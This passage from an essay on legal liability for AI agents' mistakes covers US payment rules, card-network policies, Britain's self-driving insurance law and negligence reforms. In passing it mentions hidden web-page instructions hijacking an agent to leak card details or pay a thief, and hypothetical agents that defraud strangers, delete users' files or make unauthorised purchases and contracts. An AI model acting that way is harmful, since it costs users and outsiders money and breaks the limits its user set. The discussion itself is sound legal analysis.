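Federal payment law gives people stronger protection against theft. Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, what a consumer owes after losing a card depends on how quickly she reports it:

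- up to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss;
- up to $500 if she takes longer; and
- an unlimited amount for later thefts if an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she does not report it within 60 days.

For a report that comes after the two days but before the 60-day limit, the calculation is

consumer's loss = min($500, min($50, A) + B)

where A is what the thief took in the first two business days and B is what he took between then and her report. In the CFPB's example, a thief steals a card on Monday, and the owner learns of it that day but waits until Friday to report it. If he takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she owes $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150.

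Carelessness cannot increase these amounts. The commentary's example is a person who writes her PIN on her debit card. In a negligence case, a jury might find her half to blame for a $3,000 theft and leave her to bear $1,500 of the loss, but under Regulation E she owes at most $50 if she reports it in time. The bank cannot raise the limits by contract. The usual limit on unauthorised credit card charges is also $50, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes.

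A rule like this would help users of agents a lot, because they would no longer have to argue about whether they should have read a prompt or watched the screen. But the rule applies only to unauthorised transfers.

### Whether the user's own agent can make an unauthorised payment

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if she gave that person her card or login details, his transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank that he may no longer make them, even if he spends more than she allowed.

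Lawyers at the firm Goodwin think the same rule applies when a user gives her login details to an AI agent instead of a person. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes the matter as largely settled between users and banks, with the user responsible for what follows unless she had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. On this view, the bank could treat Fowler's eggs as an authorised purchase, although he never agreed to buy them.

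Chargeflow (2026), a company that helps merchants with payment disputes, notes that Regulation E does not specify whether an agent counts as a "person" with authority to transfer money. That uncertainty may not help the user much, because the bank can call the payment authorised in either case. If the agent is a person, the user gave it her login details, and if it is only a tool, she used it to make the payment herself.

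The user has a better argument if a criminal hijacks the agent. The CFPB's commentary elsewhere treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the card or login details through fraud or robbery. Elena should therefore be protected if hidden instructions on a web page lead her agent to reveal her debit card number and a thief uses it. If the instructions instead lead the agent to pay the thief directly, the bank can argue that her own agent sent the money, even though her loss is the same and she had no more chance of preventing it.

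A user who paid by credit card has another option. Under Regulation Z, which governs credit cards, a purchase is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the user can also dispute goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If she wins, the merchant usually bears the loss, although it may have shipped exactly what the agent ordered. This could be unfair to a small shop that had no part in choosing the agent.

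It is much less settled whether the user can recover the money from the company behind the agent. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but with only one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck luggage. The user would argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the company would argue that she never said so. The firm thinks courts would have to decide such disputes case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

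In March 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* called on the CFPB to update Regulation E, arguing that consumers whose agents buy the wrong thing would lack the dispute rights they have for other electronic payments. Chargeflow had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents by November.

### What the card networks have promised

The card companies have moved faster than the regulators. Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Companies offering these payments through Visa must register, verify users' instructions, enforce the limits they set and keep records. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents that spring, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, although the company had launched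 products for them.

Visa's rules leave the loss with the user. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a provision making the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". It also found no special category for agent errors in either network's public dispute guides. The records may still help a user who sues the company behind the agent, since they could prove that she asked for ten filters, but they may not explain why the agent ordered 100.

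On 14 April, American Express announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). Its *The next generation of commerce* describes this as a future benefit for US credit card customers. The company would cover the full price and other reasonable charges if a purchase differed from a request that the customer had authenticated and the agent had sent to American Express. The customer would first have to try to return the item. The published summary does not exclude careless customers.

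That is close to a private no-fault scheme, but it covers only errors that are easy to verify. Claims may fail if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" hotel. A customer who asked for a nonstop flight could prove that a connecting flight was wrong, but the traveller with one hour to clear customs might recover nothing. Fowler might not have qualified either, because he hadn't authorised any purchase that American Express could compare with the eggs. The company can also change the terms at any time.

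The table shows how much Elena's position could depend on details that she may never have considered.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses her debit card, and she reports it within two business days | The bank, apart from $50 |
| She types 100 instead of 10 on a site with no chance to correct it | The shop, if she returns the filters unused |
| Her agent orders 100 instead of 10 with her debit card | Elena, unless the shop takes them back or she recovers from the agent's supplier |
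| Her agent does so with her credit card | Perhaps the shop, if she refuses the delivery and wins the dispute |
| A registered agent does so with her American Express card, after the protection begins | American Express, if she cannot return them |
| Her agent pays in a stablecoin, a digital token tied to a currency | Elena, usually with no right to reverse the payment |

FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins without human involvement. x402 has no procedure for disputing a charge, so a user who lets an agent choose how to pay could lose her usual protection without knowing it.

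### Britain's insurer-first rule for self-driving cars

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, accident victims can be compensated before anyone works out who was to blame. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for the resulting deaths, injuries and property damage. The victim, who may be the person in the driver's seat, does not have to prove that the car was defective or that its maker was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

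The user's own fault still matters in three situations:

- If an injured person's carelessness contributed to the accident, the insurer can reduce the payment, as in an ordinary negligence case.
- The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was entirely due to his negligence in letting it drive itself when that was not appropriate.
- The policy can exclude or limit payment to an insured person for an accident caused by software changes that the policy prohibits, or by his failure to install an update that he knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was critical to safety.

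So even this scheme considers what the owner should have known (constructive knowledge), but only on a narrow question. An insurer could ask whether he should have recognised an urgent safety update, which might depend on the message on his dashboard, but it could not refuse to pay because he should have known that self-driving software makes mistakes.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with criminal liability. The "user-in-charge", the person who could take over the controls, generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. He can lose that protection if the car signals him to take over with enough notice and he does not. He also remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. McGee would not have had this protection for his crash in *Benavides*, because Autopilot always required a driver's attention.

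*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends a similar approach for AI agents. It sorts them into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, liability would shift gradually to developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers' liability would be heaviest at level 5. It also suggests insurance that pays victims promptly and recovers the cost later.

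Linking liability to control is sensible, but the levels would be hard to apply to an agent with several settings. An agent might be at level 2 when it asks before every deletion, and at level 4 after its user switches on automatic approval. If that change moved liability to the developer, the levels would reward users for paying less attention, as the contractor test can. A court would also need to consider who chose the setting and what that person knew about it.

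A scheme for AI agents that copied the 2018 Act too closely would not cover Baude's loss. Under the Act, the insurer does not have to pay for damage to the self-driving car itself or to property in the custody of the person in charge. An equivalent rule for agents might cover a colleague's manuscript but not the user's own syllabus. Parliament could also rely on a decades-old system of compulsory motor insurance, and it was dealing mostly with crashes. Insurers would find it harder to price cover for an agent that might delete a photograph or attack a storage company.

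A public fund could remove the need for an insurer. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return it bars most lawsuits seeking compensation for them. The United States has a smaller scheme for childhood vaccines, funded by a tax on each dose. Haykel lists no-fault compensation as a policy option for agents and calls it a "net". He contrasts it with the "stick" of lawsuits and the "carrot" of legal immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits.

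The cost could be low for common losses. In the earlier invented example, a charge of 50 cents per user would cover every loss, before administrative costs. But a flat charge gives developers no reason to prevent accidents. To give them one, the charge would need to rise with losses, so that a developer whose agents lost twice as many files paid twice as much.

### The least-cost avoider

Regulation E and the British Act both put the first loss on a company that may have done nothing wrong. Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff gave a general reason for this in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They thought courts should replace Judge Hand's formula with the question of which party was in the best position to weigh precautions against losses and act on the result. In their view, that party should bear the loss, which would give it a reason to find the right precautions itself.

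Applied to agents, the argument for making the developer pay is roughly this:

1. The developer knows more than an ordinary user about how often the agent fails and why.
2. The developer can reduce the risk more cheaply, by changing one design that millions of people use.
3. The developer can insure against the remaining losses or spread them through its prices, while one user may lose a year's work.
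4. The developer should therefore bear these losses, whether or not anyone can prove that it was careless.

The first premise is right about failure rates, but the user knows which files matter. The second premise holds for some precautions. A developer can keep deleted files for 30 days at little cost, which a user can't arrange. But only the user can decide not to give the agent his medical records. The third premise concerns spreading losses, which Calabresi treated as a separate goal from preventing them. It supports making the developer pay even when neither side could have prevented the accident.

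Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, agrees that the developer is generally, but not always, the least-cost avoider. Herbosch would hold accountable a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool with a known error rate, or someone who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. Under this approach, users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. Baude would therefore be better protected than a user who had read a clear warning about deletion and could easily have prevented it.

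If the developer always pays, users may stop taking care. Regulation E partly addresses this problem for stolen cards, because the consumer can still lose $50 and has a strong reason to report the theft quickly. A scheme for agents could similarly leave users with the first $50 of a loss and require them to report it promptly, while the files might still be recoverable. Card theft is an imperfect comparison, because people choose to use agents and benefit from them.

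**Heavy use** is a less obvious problem. Suppose every task has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, an expected loss of 5 cents per task. A user who runs ten tasks a month creates 50 cents of expected losses, while one who runs 10,000 creates $500. If both pay the same subscription, careful occasional users will subsidise the heavy user, who has no reason to cut back on tasks of little value. Developers could address this by charging per task, and many already charge by usage. Under negligence law, the developer has little reason to limit use, because it owes nothing if it takes reasonable care, however many tasks it encourages people to run.

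Herbosch points out that early use of an agent can help developers improve it, which benefits people who have not bought it yet. The developer can't charge those people, so making the developer pay for every early accident could delay a product that would do more good than harm. Hyperdimensional notes that American law has limited the liability of several innovative industries, including rocket launch.

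But if everyone benefits from the experiment, the unlucky user should not necessarily have to pay for it. Herbosch suggests that society could bear part of the risk. Congress did something similar in 1986, when it limited lawsuits against childhood vaccine makers and created the no-fault scheme.

### A malfunction rule for negligence

Only a legislature, or a court willing to make a large change, could adopt strict liability or public funds. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, wants judges to extend negligence law in two smaller ways.

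The first would relax the economic-loss rule. If a model defrauds a stranger while trying to keep its user's business profitable, the developer may owe that stranger nothing under the current rule, even if it tested the model carelessly. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee it had reason to distrust. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even closer to the wrongdoing than the bank was, because it made the agent.

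The other proposal is a malfunction doctrine. Ramakrishnan would let a claimant ask a jury to decide whether the developer was careless by showing that the model did something comparable to a serious wrong, or clearly violated a legitimate expectation of safety. The claimant would not need an expert to identify the mistake in the model's training, and the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. Product liability law in many states already lets claimants use an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect. Negligence law has a related rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless.

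This would help Baude, who cannot see how Anthropic trained Claude. It might also help him find a lawyer, since hiring a machine-learning expert could cost more than his files were worth. Ramakrishnan adds that many independent experts used to work for the big AI companies or need their cooperation, so some may be reluctant to testify against them.

Herbosch is more confident in the existing system and thinks negligence and product liability need only targeted adjustments. One change would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, making the developer strictly liable for the harm it causes. Another would borrow the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases. If there was a 40 percent probability that careless development had caused a $30,000 loss, the claimant would receive $12,000. He would otherwise receive nothing, because he could not show that carelessness probably caused the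 loss.

Herbosch and Ramakrishnan would both keep tort law for agents, but they disagree about which part of it should apply. Herbosch relies mainly on product liability for claims against developers, while Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it applies whether or not an AI system is a product. For an ordinary user, the malfunction doctrine seems more practical than the training-data proposal, because the user can show that a file has disappeared but may never see the data that trained the model.

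Neither approach fully addresses harm that occurs even though the developer was careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. A malfunction rule lets the claimant reach a jury, but the claimant should still lose if the developer took reasonable care.

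Ramakrishnan's exception for economic loss is also narrow. It could cover an agent that tricks someone out of money, because that resembles fraud, but probably not one that misreads "ten filters", because carelessness with someone's money is not a crime. Ramakrishnan suggests that the duty might one day extend to agents that make contracts they should not, which could cover a case like the Davos sponsorship. Fowler could argue that spending his money without permission was close enough to theft to qualify. But if he had asked Operator to buy eggs and it had bought the wrong ones, he would probably have no negligence claim.
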